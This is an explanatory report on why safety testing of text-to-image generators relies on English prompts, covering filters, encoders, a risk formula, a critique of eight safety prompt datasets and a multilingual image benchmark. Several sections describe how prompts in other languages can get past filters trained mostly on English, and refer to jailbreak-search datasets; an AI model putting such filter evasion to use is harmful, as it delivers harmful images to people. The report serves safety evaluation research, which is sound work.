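# English-language bias in the safety evaluation of text-to-image models, and how training language affects attack results

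## How an image generator reads a prompt, and where language matters

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written request, called a prompt. Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E made these models popular in 2022, and people now use them for illustration, advertising and fun. Some people also request harmful images, such as gore, sexual images or hateful caricatures, which developers try to prevent with safeguards. Researchers test the safeguards by sending prompts that ask for harmful images and counting how many the model produces. Nearly all of these test prompts are in English, although people use the models all over the world.

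An English-only test could overstate or understate how safe a system is in other languages, because the safeguards and the generator can both fail on non-English prompts, with opposite effects. A prompt in another language might slip past safeguards that learned mostly from English, which would make the English results too optimistic. But the generator may also have learned mostly from English, in which case it will misinterpret the same prompt and produce no harmful picture.

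### From prompt to picture

In *Text to Image Generation*, Reviriego and Merino-Gómez (2022) gave three generators the same five harmless prompts in English, Spanish, Basque and Latin. This section uses one of those prompts, "a group of elephants walking in muddy water", to explain how a generator works.

Commercial services usually check a prompt with a filter before making an image. The filter may be a word list or a classifier. A word list only looks for forbidden strings, so an English list won't catch Basque words. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples of acceptable and unacceptable prompts, and it can catch wording that isn't in those examples. How well it does this in another language depends on the languages in the examples and on the language model it is built on. Some newer systems use a general-purpose language model instead. In Microsoft's Lens, an image model from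 May 2026, prompts first go to a "reasoner", a separate language model (GPT-5.5 by default) that rewrites vague requests as detailed prompts and can reject inappropriate ones (*Lens*, 2026). People who run an open model on their own computers often have no prompt filter.

The tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. Developers usually build this vocabulary from the most frequent strings of characters in a large body of text. If that text is mostly English, common English words get a token each, while Basque words tend to be split into several short fragments. A fragment means little on its own, so the next component has to combine more tokens to represent a Basque word, and it was trained on fewer examples of how those tokens combine.

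That next component is the text encoder, a neural network that turns the tokens into embeddings, the numbers that guide the image generator. If the encoder has learned a language well, it gives similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings. In the standard design, the image generator receives only the embeddings, not the prompt itself. If the encoder gives the Basque sentence embeddings that have nothing to do with elephants, the generator will draw whatever those embeddings represent instead.

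In most systems, the image generator is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, guided by the prompt's embeddings. During training, developers add noise to captioned images, and the model learns to recover each image using its caption's embedding. It thus learns which embeddings go with which visual features.

Multimodal language models, which here means language models that also generate images, have no separate text encoder and use one set of weights to both process the prompt and generate the image. Derakhshani, Varghese and colleagues (2025) built one, NeoBabel, by adding 8,192 image tokens to the vocabulary of Google's language model Gemma-2. NeoBabel reads the prompt and then fills in a grid of image tokens, which is 16 by 16 for a 256-by-256-pixel image.

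Last, an image filter may check the finished picture. The one that ships with Stable Diffusion uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that places pictures and texts in a shared numerical space. According to *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a paper about a public exercise in finding harmful outputs, this filter blocks any picture that lies too close to one of 17 preset "sensitive concepts". It checks only the picture, so the language of the prompt can't affect it directly. The choice of concepts can still matter, because a picture that is offensive in one country will pass if it resembles none of the 17.

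For the elephant prompts, the August 2022 version of Midjourney captured the meaning reasonably well in English, lost part of the content in Spanish, and produced completely unrelated pictures in Basque and Latin. DALL-E 2 and Craiyon, a much smaller open model, did about as well in Spanish as in English and much worse in Basque and Latin. This was a small exploration with 60 sets of pictures and no numerical score, but the gap was large enough to see without one. All three systems are now outdated.

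An unrelated picture can mislead a safety test. If the prompt had asked for something harmful, the Basque version would have returned something harmless, and a careless tester would have counted it as a success for the safeguards. A comprehension failure is a harmless or garbled image that results because the model did not understand the prompt. Experiments with Chinese translations of unsafe prompts have since quantified such failures.

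### "Trained on English" can mean three things

A model's pre-training language distribution is the share of each language in the data on which the model or its text encoder was first trained. One figure per language does not fully describe an image system, because the system has at least three separate sets of training data, each with its own mix of languages: the captions of the training images, the text used to train the text encoder, and the examples used to train the filters.

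The captions are the best documented, thanks to one public dataset. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) collected images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, together with their alt-text, the short description that a page stores for readers who can't see the picture. They sorted the descriptions by language with an automatic detector, then used CLIP models to filter out pairs whose text and picture didn't match closely enough, which removed around 90% of the material. For English they used OpenAI's CLIP and required a similarity of at least 0.28. For all other text they used a multilingual version and required 0.26, so the selection of Persian captions depended on how well the multilingual model handled Persian. The final dataset contains 5.85 billion pairs.

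| Part of LAION-5B | Image-text pairs | Share of the whole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 2.32 billion | 39.7% |
| More than 100 other languages | 2.26 billion | 38.6% |
| No language detected | 1.27 billion | 21.7% |

Within the multilingual part, which has 2.26 billion pairs, the most common languages are Russian (10.6%), French (7.4%), German and Spanish (6.6% each) and Chinese (6.3%). As a share of the whole dataset, Russian comes to about 4% and Chinese to about 2.4%, so English is nearly ten times as common as Russian, the next most common language. The part with no detected language consists largely of short texts such as product and place names, plus some noise. A model also learns from these pairs, which can't sensibly be assigned to a language.

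The early Stable Diffusion models were trained mostly on the English part of LAION-5B, so saying simply that they learned from LAION-5B makes their training data sound more multilingual than it was. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* reports that the first stage used the English part and most later stages used subsets of it selected for visual appeal. One stage of 194,000 steps, about a sixth of the 1.17 million behind version 1.4, used high-resolution images from the whole of LAION-5B, presumably with some captions in other languages. The card warns that results with non-English prompts are "significantly worse", and that the model often treats white and Western culture as the default. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stability AI repeated the warning about mainly English captions.

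Stable Diffusion v1 used CLIP's text encoder and kept it fixed, so the encoder learned nothing from the LAION captions. OpenAI had already trained it on 400 million image-text pairs to give matching images and texts similar embeddings. OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP says that nobody had purposefully trained or evaluated the model in any language but English, and that its use "should be limited to English language use cases". Because the captions and the encoder were both English in these early models, confusing the language of one with the language of the other did no harm, and people continued to do it.

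Filters are the least documented of the three. Several known filters process only images. Schuhmann and colleagues tagged about 3% of LAION-5B as sexual content with a classifier that works on CLIP embeddings, and Microsoft cleaned the training images for *Lens* with an image classifier fine-tuned for the same purpose. This kind of cleaning also affects what a generator can draw, whatever the language of the prompt. Prompt filters read text, so the language of the examples ought to matter most for them, but they are also the filters developers disclose the least about. Microsoft's appendix on risks has one sentence on the reasoner's ability to reject requests and gives no rejection rates for any language. Filters also make errors on unfamiliar varieties of English.

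### Encoders that read many languages

By 2025 developers had begun to replace CLIP with large language models, the kind of network behind chatbots, so the encoder was no longer tied to the captions. ByteDance made this change in *Seedream 2.0* (2025) because the usual encoders, CLIP and Google's T5, don't understand Chinese well, while large language models often handle many languages. A language model's embeddings are distributed so differently from those of CLIP or T5 that training the image generator on them became unstable, and ByteDance first had to fine-tune the language model on image-text pairs.

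Seedream 2.0's encoder is a Chinese-English language model that ByteDance developed itself, and its training images have short and long captions in both languages. The team also collected pictures of specifically Chinese food, plants, buildings and folk customs, some of them by hand. Translating existing captions could not have supplied these pictures, because translation adds text but no new images.

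That distinction makes "share of the training data" slippery, since other Chinese-English models got their second language in quite different ways:

- The developers of *InternVL-U* (2026) translated their English captions into Chinese across the dataset.
- For *SeFi-Image* (2026), a small vision-language model wrote new captions in both languages for all 450 million images.
- *CTA-Flux* (2025) gives the plainest figure, roughly 60% Chinese and 40% English in about a billion pairs, mostly from internal Chinese collections. The model has two encoders, one for each language, and works best when it receives the request in both.

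A reader who saw only the percentages would learn little about which of these models had seen pictures from China.

Microsoft took the opposite route from Seedream with Lens, using GPT-4.1 to write a detailed English caption, averaging about 109 words, for each of 800 million images. Other languages appear in the captions only where they quote text visible in the images, which is left untranslated. Microsoft used GPT-OSS, an open language model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters, as the encoder and kept its weights fixed during training. Lens still follows prompts in Chinese, French and several other common languages.

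An image generator trained without Chinese captions can still respond to Chinese prompts, probably because its language model was trained on a lot of both Chinese and English text. Such a model gives the two words for "elephant" similar numerical representations. The generator learns from English captions to associate those representations with pictures of elephants, so the Chinese word produces pictures of elephants too.

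Microsoft tested the idea by training four small image models that differed only in their encoder. One used GPT-OSS, and the others used three sizes of the language model Qwen3. All four learned from the same 130 million images with English captions. The team then scored them on prompts in English, Chinese, French, Japanese and Spanish using GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number, colour and position. It concluded that a strong encoder lets an image model handle other languages without any multilingual image-text data, and chose GPT-OSS as the encoder.

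On OneIG, a broader benchmark with an English and a Chinese part, the finished Lens scores 0.557 in English and 0.525 in Chinese, a modest drop. FLUX.2-Klein, a larger open model, falls from 0.532 to 0.430, while Qwen-Image, from the Chinese company Alibaba, rises slightly from 0.539 to 0.548. The benchmark also scores how well a model draws lettering, so part of any gap may have nothing to do with understanding the prompt. The Lens paper states that quality may be lower outside English, and that a good encoder "cannot fully replace direct training" on multilingual image-text data. All five languages in the encoder experiment also have huge amounts of text online, so we can learn little from it about low-resource languages, which have little text in the usual training data.

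There is direct evidence that the language of the training captions still matters. Derakhshani and colleagues translated the captions of several datasets to train NeoBabel in English, Chinese, Dutch, French, Hindi and Persian. Going by the dataset sizes, English makes up about 31% of the 124 million pairs, and each of the other languages about 14%. They also translated two English benchmarks, GenEval and DPG, to cover the same six languages. NeoBabel scored 0.75 and 0.68 on them, against 0.64 and 0.59 for BLIP3-o 8B, a larger model that is also built on a multilingual language model and does about as well in English. The comparison probably favors NeoBabel, since the team tested on the same six languages they had chosen for training. But the 0.11 gap on GenEval, between models that perform about equally in English, is hard to explain if multilingual ability came only from the language model.

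Some systems translate every prompt into English first, as Reviriego and Merino-Gómez recommended for small languages in 2022. The encoder then receives only English, and handling other languages is left to the translator. Derakhshani and colleagues object that translation takes time and loses meaning, as with the Dutch "gezellig", a mix of cosy and convivial with no English equivalent. NeoBabel handled prompts 2.8 times as fast as a translate-then-generate pipeline, with 59% less memory. For safety, the position of the prompt filter matters more. A filter placed before the translator has to handle the original language, such as Basque, while one placed after it handles only English but is vulnerable to translation errors.

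### Why risk need not follow training share

For a harmful picture to reach the user, three things have to happen in a row. The prompt gets past the prompt filter, the generator produces an image that really shows the harm, and the image gets past the image filter. The chances multiply:

*chance of a delivered unsafe image = chance the prompt passes the filter × chance the image then shows the harm × chance the image passes the image filter*

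Here are three cases with invented numbers. The last factor is set to 1, as if there were no image filter.

| Invented case | Prompt passes | Image shows the harm | Image passes | Delivered unsafe image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.09 |
| A well-understood but poorly filtered language | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.42 |
| A barely understood language | 0.95 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.019 |

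Suppose the table also lists the three languages from most to least common in the training data, starting with English. Going down the table, the risk first rises almost fivefold and then drops to about a fifth of the English level. The filter and the generator's grasp of the prompt both get steadily worse, but these changes push the risk in opposite directions. So the risk need not rise or fall steadily with a language's share of the training data, though with other numbers it could do either. An image filter that stopped half of the harmful pictures from each language would halve every result without changing the order.

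The low result in the third row depends on a weak text encoder. If the developer installs a better encoder but leaves the prompt filter alone, the chance that the image shows the harm might rise from 0.02 to 0.10. Speakers of the language would still find the generator nearly useless, but the result would be 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095, slightly above English. If the chance reached 0.70, the result would be 0.67, by far the highest in the table. An encoder like GPT-OSS raises this chance for many languages at once but does not improve a separate prompt filter. This mismatch is less of a problem when one language model both encodes and filters prompts. Microsoft notes that GPT-OSS can also serve as the Lens reasoner without using extra memory, and the filter can then at least read any language that the encoder reads well.

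Measuring the formula's factors separately can give the wrong result, because the middle factor concerns only the prompts that passed the filter, and those may be unusual. In another invented example, half of the test prompts are plain requests, which the filter always stops and which would always have produced the harm. The other half are vague requests, which always pass and produce the harm one time in five. The filter lets through 0.5 of the prompts, and with the filter off, 0.6 of all prompts produce the harm. Multiplying the two gives 0.30, but the true rate is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. To avoid this error, a tester has to run the same prompts through the whole system, or record what happened to each prompt at each stage.

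Published studies mostly report one of two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wants, as each study defines it. The unsafe score is the share of images made from one prompt that a safety classifier labels unsafe. If a tester makes 20 images from a prompt and the classifier flags 7, the unsafe score is 0.35. The attack success rate for the same prompt depends on what counts as an attempt. If an attempt is a single image, the rate is also 0.35. If an attempt is a batch of four images and one unsafe image is enough for success, the rate is about 0.82, assuming the images are independent.

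The two numbers also tend to measure different parts of the system. An unsafe score from an open model with its filters off measures roughly the middle factor, while an attack success rate on a commercial service measures the whole product. If that rate is low for some language, a filter may have worked or the generator may not have followed the prompt, and you can't tell which from the rate alone.

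## Why the test prompts are in English: a count of eight public datasets

*A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) counted the prompts in each language across eight public datasets of safety prompts. Researchers use such datasets to test image generators and to train filters for them. An automatic language detector labelled 113,004 of the 119,561 prompts (94.5%) as English. All other languages together made up 1.6%.

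The review focused mainly on kinds of harm, which the datasets also cover unevenly. About 49% of the prompts concern sexual content, and no other kind of harm exceeds 7.72%. A researcher who downloads all eight datasets therefore gets many English requests for sexual images but relatively few prompts for any other single kind of harm.

### Who or what wrote the prompts

| Dataset | Prompts | Share | Origin |
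| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeGenExplicit56k | 55,993 | 46.8% | Captions that software wrote for sexually explicit images |
| LatentGuardCoPro | 46,072 | 38.5% | Prompts that a language model wrote from a list of unsafe concepts |
| ART | 6,571 | 5.5% | Public websites where people share prompts |
| I2P | 4,522 | 3.8% | Users of Stable Diffusion |
| P4D | 4,467 | 3.7% | Software that searches for weaknesses in safeguards |
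| Adversarial Nibbler | 924 | 0.8% | Participants in a public exercise |
| MMA Diffusion | 812 | 0.7% | Software that searches for weaknesses in safeguards |
| SneakyPrompt | 200 | 0.2% | Software that searches for weaknesses in safeguards |

Software generated the two largest datasets, which make up 85% of the collection. People wrote at most about a tenth of it, namely the prompts in ART, I2P and Adversarial Nibbler. The 98.4% English figure therefore mostly reflects the language in which a few research teams had software generate prompts. It is much weaker evidence of the language people use to ask for harmful images.

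The smaller datasets could have a higher share of non-English prompts than the eight datasets combined. If all the non-English prompts came from the six smallest datasets, they would make up about 10% of the prompts in those six. Bavalatti and colleagues don't break down languages by dataset, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to about 10%.

### How far to trust the count

| Detected language | Prompts | Share of the sum |
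| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 113,004 | 98.40% |
| Swahili | 636 | 0.55% |
| French | 267 | 0.23% |
| Italian | 204 | 0.18% |
| Portuguese | 137 | 0.12% |
| Dutch | 136 | 0.12% |
| Urdu | 117 | 0.10% |
| Hindi | 100 | 0.09% |
| Spanish | 85 | 0.07% |
| Polish | 66 | 0.06% |
| Six other languages together | 89 | 0.08% |
| Sum of the rows | 114,841 | 100% |

The rows add up to 4,720 fewer prompts than the collection holds, and the published percentages are based on the smaller total. Bavalatti and colleagues give the collection's size as about 115,000 in one passage, so they may have run the language detector on an earlier version. The gap makes little difference to the main result, because English would still account for 94.5% of the prompts even if every missing one were in another language.

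Swahili's second place in the table is harder to believe, because it has far less text online than French or Spanish. The language detector, *xlm-roberta-base-language-detection* from Hugging Face, must assign every prompt one of 20 languages, even if the prompt is a string of invented words.

Bavalatti and colleagues found many strings in the collection that have no meaning in any language, especially in MMA Diffusion and SafeGenExplicit56k. The non-word "araffe", apparently a quirk of captioning software, appears nearly 3,000 times in SafeGenExplicit56k. A classifier that must assign a language to such text could well label some of it Swahili.

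The detector's published accuracy doesn't rule this out. It labelled 99.6% of its 10,000 test texts correctly, but these were real texts in the 20 languages, so the score is weak evidence of how it handles nonsense. The test was also too small to settle the matter for ordinary English, because getting all 500 English texts right is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, the detector would mislabel about 680 of 113,000 English prompts, more than the total in the Swahili row.

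The detected mix of languages also looks wrong for prompts from real users. Prompts in *DiffusionDB*, a collection of 14 million images made with Stable Diffusion, are "mostly English", with some in Spanish, Chinese and Russian. In the safety datasets, the detector found 85 Spanish prompts, 6 Russian ones and no Chinese ones, although it can recognize Chinese. Some of the Swahili may be genuine, since Adversarial Nibbler was open to the public, but the 636 prompts labeled Swahili would be more than two thirds of that dataset.

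Most of the Swahili row is therefore probably mislabelled. Nobody seems to have published a check, though a Swahili speaker could do one by reading the 636 prompts. Without that row, the share of other languages falls from 1.6% to about 1%, and some of the remaining labels are probably wrong too. The detector also undercounts other languages, because it gives each prompt a single label, so a mostly English sentence with a few Hindi words will probably count as English. The count shows that nearly all the prompts are in English, but it isn't accurate enough to rank the other languages.

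### How English got into the prompts

I2P, short for Inappropriate Image Prompts, shows how a dataset can end up in English without anyone deciding to leave out other languages. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, collected it in September and October 2022 from Lexica, a searchable archive of images and prompts from Stable Diffusion's official chat server. They searched for 26 English words and phrases and kept the prompts behind the top 250 images for each. After they removed duplicates, 4,703 prompts remained. (The review has 4,522, for reasons it doesn't give.)

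Lexica's search used CLIP to compare the English keyword with the images, not with the wording of the prompts. A Polish prompt could have turned up if its image matched. But Stable Diffusion in 2022 handled other languages badly, so a Polish prompt for a violent scene would often have produced a different image, which the search would have missed. The method therefore favoured prompts that the model had rendered accurately, and those were mostly in English.

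Many users who think in another language probably switched to English because Stable Diffusion's developers had warned of worse results in other languages. If so, a collection of their prompts reflects what the model could handle in 2022 more than the languages its users speak.

Some of the standard tools also work best in English. CLIP, which OpenAI recommends for English only, was used to select the best caption for each image in SafeGenExplicit56k. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used CLIP to remove prompts that were too similar to others in the set. A team that wanted to do the same in Hindi would first have to find a replacement and check that it works.

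The classifiers used to evaluate the images also reflect the standards of a particular country, although they don't take the prompts as input. Schramowski and colleagues used Q16, which was trained on ratings of images by people in the United States. Translating the prompts would not have changed the standards it applied.

Reusing a test set lets researchers compare new results with earlier ones. Schramowski and colleagues ran I2P on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on version 2.0, for which the developers had filtered sexual images out of the training data. The share of inappropriate sexual images fell from 0.35 to 0.29, but the share across all seven categories barely changed, from 0.39 to 0.40. The comparison is informative because both models received the same prompts. A new Turkish test set would have no earlier scores for comparison.

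Researchers also build new datasets from old ones. Zhang and colleagues took prompts for sexual, violent and disturbing images directly from earlier datasets, including I2P. *JailbreakDiffBench* combines prompts from I2P, DiffusionDB and four other sources, and its plans for future work cover more kinds of models and defences but no further languages. The 26 English search terms chosen for I2P in 2022 therefore still affect tests in 2026.

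Researchers more likely chose English so that colleagues everywhere could read, check and reuse their test sets than because they read only English. I2P comes from Darmstadt in Germany and T2I-RiskyPrompt from Tianjin in China, and both teams could surely have written prompts in the local language.

Checking prompts also takes a lot of work. For *FVH-Bench*, another recent benchmark, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had five people review each candidate prompt, and at least four had to approve it. Repeating this in ten languages would require five qualified readers for each language.

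### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks cover more kinds of harm and have better quality control, but they are no more multilingual. For example, Zhang and colleagues began T2I-RiskyPrompt with 12,251 candidate prompts, some from existing datasets and some from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They then used GPT-4o to rewrite all of them so that their fluency, length and style were more uniform. After the team removed near-duplicates and prompts that failed to produce the intended harm on two image models, 6,432 prompts in 14 categories remained. The examples they print are in English, and their account of the procedure doesn't mention language.

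They also compared their set with five others, including I2P and T2ISafety, which has about 70,000 prompts. The comparison has columns for the number of categories and prompts, how clear and effective the prompts are, and whether people checked them, but none for language.

One of the measures, perplexity, does bear on translation. It measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and natural sentences usually score low. I2P scores 2,587 and T2ISafety 2,613, against 86 for T2I-RiskyPrompt. I2P's prompts are real, but many are far from ordinary sentences, and a translator would often have to guess what they mean. T2I-RiskyPrompt's rewritten prompts should be much easier to translate, but rewriting everything in one uniform style would probably remove any code-mixing, the use of two or more languages in one sentence, which is how many multilingual people write.

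FVH-Bench, from October 2026, tests for images that are harmful because of what people can do with them, such as forged records or posters with dangerous medical advice. Zhu and colleagues sent 669 prompts to 11 current image generators. GPT-5.4 drafted the prompts from English instructions, and the prompts also appear to be in English. The team lists several limitations, including that the prompts don't reflect how often people make such requests, but doesn't list language as one.

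Language should matter a great deal in this test because many of the images contain text, and a forged notice is not much use if it is misspelled. Microsoft reports that *Lens* has trouble drawing text in Japanese and French, even though it can follow prompts in French. Some generators might therefore produce less usable forgeries in a French version of FVH-Bench, at least until their spelling improves. Safeguards might also be worse at recognizing forged French documents, and an English test can't measure either effect.

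None of these papers explains its use of English when describing its prompts. The closest caveat is in the documentation of I2P, where Schramowski and colleagues write that inappropriateness "varies between cultures". This concerns what counts as harm, and would apply even to a perfect translation.

Multilingual safety testing is further along for models that read images and answer in text. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) starts from an English benchmark with eight kinds of harm and translates both the questions and the text inside the images. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) similarly covers an existing set of 1,680 harmful questions in 12 languages and checks the translations. Both projects inherit the choice of harms from their English originals, but they show that translating a safety benchmark is practical. The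 main extra difficulty with image generators is recognizing when a model has misunderstood a prompt.

### The best case for testing in English

There is a reasonable argument that English tests are enough. Most training captions are in English, so image generators interpret English prompts most accurately. A generator has to interpret a harmful request correctly to fulfil it, so English prompts should produce the most harmful images. The English result should then be a worst-case figure for all languages, and a model that passes in English should be at least as safe in Basque.

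The argument needs two assumptions:

1. The generator understands other languages less well than English, or at most equally well.
2. The safeguards work at least as well in other languages as in English.

If both are true, the conclusion follows, because every factor in the chance of a delivered unsafe image is then at its highest in English. If only the second one fails, English can still be the worst case, provided that the generator's understanding drops by more than the filter does. Leaving image filters aside, the condition is:

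*pass rate in the other language ÷ pass rate in English ≤ chance of harm in English ÷ chance of harm in the other language*

The pass rate is the share of prompts that get past the prompt filter, and the chance of harm is the share of those prompts whose images show harm. With the invented numbers from the previous section, the left side for the well-understood but poorly filtered language is 0.60 ÷ 0.10 = 6 and the right side is 0.90 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.3, so English is not the worst case. For the barely understood language, the left side is 9.5 and the right side is 45, so English is the worst case.

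Comparisons between models give good evidence that better understanding of prompts leads to more harmful images. Zhang and colleagues tested eight open models and counted a prompt as successful if at least one of two images showed the intended harm. The average success rate was 0.79 for the old Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.92 for Stable Diffusion 3. In FVH-Bench, models that followed the prompts more faithfully also produced the intended harm more fully, and the two rankings of the 11 models were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.96). Neither study directly shows what happens when the same model gets the prompt in another language, but understanding probably matters there too.

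The first assumption was reasonable for the Stable Diffusion of 2022 but is doubtful for several current models, because not all of them were trained mainly on English captions. CTA-Flux was trained mostly on Chinese captions, and Qwen-Image does about as well in Chinese as in English. Four of the 11 generators in FVH-Bench come from the Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba. Alibaba's two Wan models had the lowest scores for following the prompts and for producing the intended harm. They may be weaker generators, or they may do better with Chinese prompts. Zhu and colleagues gave every model the same prompts, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

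Even where models still understand English best, they may now understand other languages almost as well. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two diffusion models produced no unsafe images from Chinese prompts because they didn't understand them, while multimodal language models still produced many. If so, the argument depends almost entirely on the second assumption.

The second assumption matters less when the safeguards block few requests in English. The generators in FVH-Bench refused only 2.45% of the requests on average, so if they refused none in another language, only another 2.45% would get through. For this kind of harm, the English result may therefore be close to a worst case for any language that the models understand no better than English.

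If a service blocked 95% of harmful English prompts but its filter failed completely in another language, 20 times as many harmful prompts would get through in that language. An English test is therefore least reliable as a measure of the worst case for the systems that do best on it. A developer with a good English filter has more reason to test other languages than one with hardly any filter.

The argument also covers only requests that someone has already thought of in English. It gives no upper limit for insults, symbols or stereotypes that are harmful in one place but unknown to the people who wrote the test. This is why projects such as *Going PLACES* (2026) ask people in the Global South to find harmful outputs themselves.

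An early comparison of English and Dutch shows how hard it is to check the two assumptions separately. *Unsafe Synthetic Image Generation* (Pladet, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 3, both now outdated, with 500 violent and 500 sexually explicit prompts in each language. Stable Diffusion blocked none of the violent prompts in either language. It blocked 58% of the sexually explicit prompts in English but only 11% in Dutch.

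The filter blocked images from Dutch prompts about a fifth as often as images from English ones. If it was Stable Diffusion's own filter, which checks only the finished image, a more likely explanation than a weaker filter is that the Dutch prompts produced fewer explicit images to block. This fits Pladet's finding that, for most of the combinations tested, a lower blocking rate did not mean more unsafe images.

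Pladet did report one result that was worse in Dutch. With a second, reworded set of sexually explicit prompts, Stable Diffusion blocked 75% in English and 37% in Dutch, and of the images that got through, 93.1% were safe in English and 88.9% in Dutch. The last two percentages work out to about 5 unsafe images out of 72 in English and 4 out of 36 in Dutch, far too few to conclude that Dutch was riskier.

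DALL-E 3 blocked 95% of the sexually explicit prompts in English and 94% in Dutch. With 500 prompts, a one-point difference could easily be due to chance. The similar rates are also limited evidence of safety in Dutch, because DALL-E 3 translated prompts into English before it made the images.

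## Does the model understand the prompt? A multilingual image benchmark and its translation errors

Pladet's Dutch results are hard to interpret because nobody had measured how well Stable Diffusion understood the Dutch prompts. This can be measured with harmless words. In *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models*, Saxon and Wang (2023) asked nine models for pictures of ordinary things, such as dogs, tents and guitars, in seven languages. Their benchmark, CoCo-CroLa ("Conceptual Coverage Across Languages"), measures how closely the pictures from each language resemble those from the model's main training language. The nine models are now outdated, but anyone who translates a safety test can still learn from the method and its mistakes.

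### From a noun to a score

Saxon and Wang started with the 2,000 most frequent English words in lists drawn from TV captions and novels, and added the labels of a well-known image dataset. Four commercial translation services translated these into Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Indonesian. The team then used BabelNet, a multilingual network of word meanings, to keep only nouns whose translations matched. Removing words that are also verbs, such as "hike", left 193 nouns. They used no human translators for the nouns, so that adding a language would be cheap.

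Each noun goes into the template "a photograph of ___", and the model makes ten pictures for each noun in each language, 13,510 in all. CLIP turns each picture into a vector. The similarity of two pictures, written *sim* below, is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way.

Suppose the noun is "dog" and the test language is Japanese. Let x₁ to xₙ be the vectors of the pictures from the Japanese prompt, and y₁ to yₙ those from the English prompt. Let z₁ to zₘ be the vectors of pictures from Japanese prompts for other nouns, and let t be CLIP's vector for the English word "dog".

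| Measure | Formula | A high value means that |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-consistency (Xc) | (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ sim(xᵢ, yⱼ) | the Japanese pictures look like the English ones |
| Word match (Wc) | (1/n) Σᵢ t·xᵢ | the Japanese pictures fit the English word |
| Self-consistency (Sc) | (1/(n² − n)) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ sim(xᵢ, xⱼ) | the Japanese pictures look like each other |
| Inverse distinctiveness (Dt) | (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ sim(xᵢ, zⱼ) | the "dog" pictures look like the model's pictures of other things |

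The first two measure correctness, and the other two help to show what went wrong. For example, DALL-E Mini and the larger DALL-E Mega consistently drew people when prompted in Japanese for a dog. Those pictures resemble each other, so self-consistency doesn't reveal the error, but they don't resemble the dogs drawn from the English prompt. Given Hebrew prompts, DALL-E 2 drew desert or Mediterranean scenery for "eye", and several models produced vaguely Israeli-looking landscapes for quite different nouns, which inverse distinctiveness detects.

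### What the older models understood

Here are the cross-consistency scores for five of the nine models, averaged over all nouns and multiplied by 100. CogView 2 was trained on Chinese, so its pictures are compared with those it made from Chinese prompts.

| Model | English | Spanish | German | Indonesian | Chinese | Japanese | Hebrew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 69 | 46 | 40 | 34 | 26 | 34 | 24 |
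| Stable Diffusion 2 | 76 | 54 | 51 | 37 | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| DALL-E 2 | 61 | 55 | 54 | 42 | 44 | 42 | 36 |
| AltDiffusion | 64 | 59 | 49 | 43 | 55 | 55 | 38 |
| CogView 2 | 37 | 42 | 39 | 42 | 62 | 40 | 38 |

The most informative comparison is between Stable Diffusion 2 and AltDiffusion, a version of it with a text encoder trained on several languages. Scores rose from 34 to 55 for Chinese and from 31 to 55 for Japanese, but fell from 76 to 64 for English. The score for Hebrew, which was not among the training languages, rose only from 29 to 38.

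These numbers can't be read as percentages of nouns understood, because the English score mostly reflects how similar a model's pictures of the same thing are to each other. DALL-E 2's pictures fit the English words as well as Stable Diffusion 2's do, but it scores lower in English, probably because its pictures are more varied. The scale also doesn't start at zero. CogView 2 scores around 40 in all six languages other than Chinese, and its 37 for English is higher than Stable Diffusion 2's 34 for Chinese. Comparing one model's scores across languages is therefore safer than comparing two models' scores in one language.

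The alphabet also seems to matter. If a model drew a noun correctly in Spanish, it often did so in German and Indonesian too, but results in Spanish were much less predictive of results in Japanese. *PaMuk-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern in mostly older models. Without extra training, they did poorly in Hindi and Arabic and better in Italian and French.

Saxon and Wang also tested whether a model's results on single nouns predict its results on longer prompts. They used two prompts, "a bird using a keyboard in the snow" and "a dog made of fire standing on the moon", in English, Spanish and Japanese. Models that had failed on a noun by itself also failed to draw it in the longer prompt. Two prompts are a very small test, but the result is plausible and would be useful for safety work. The noun list includes "weapon", "bullet" and "soldier", and a model that can't draw a soldier from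 the Hebrew word is unlikely to draw a massacre by soldiers from a Hebrew sentence. But a model that can draw every noun in a sentence may still get wrong who is doing what to whom.

### When the translation is wrong

A year later, Saxon, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Translation?*, had fluent speakers check three of the noun lists. The speakers questioned 4.7% of the Spanish translations, 8.8% of the Chinese and 12.9% of the Japanese. These figures are upper limits on the error rates, because the speakers marked any translation they would have worded differently, including a Chinese word for "father" that they found too informal.

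Some of the errors were serious. The Spanish list translated "tent" as *tienda*, which can mean a tent but more often means a shop. A model that draws a shop for *tienda* has interpreted the word correctly, but CoCo-CroLa compares the shop with tents from the English prompt and records a failure. When the team changed the word to *tienda de acampar*, which can only mean a tent, AltDiffusion's score for the noun rose by about 0.35, compared with its Spanish average of 0.59.

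| Noun | Language | Usual meaning of the original translation | Change after correction, AltDiffusion | Change, Stable Diffusion 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tent | Spanish | shop | +0.35 | +0.01 |
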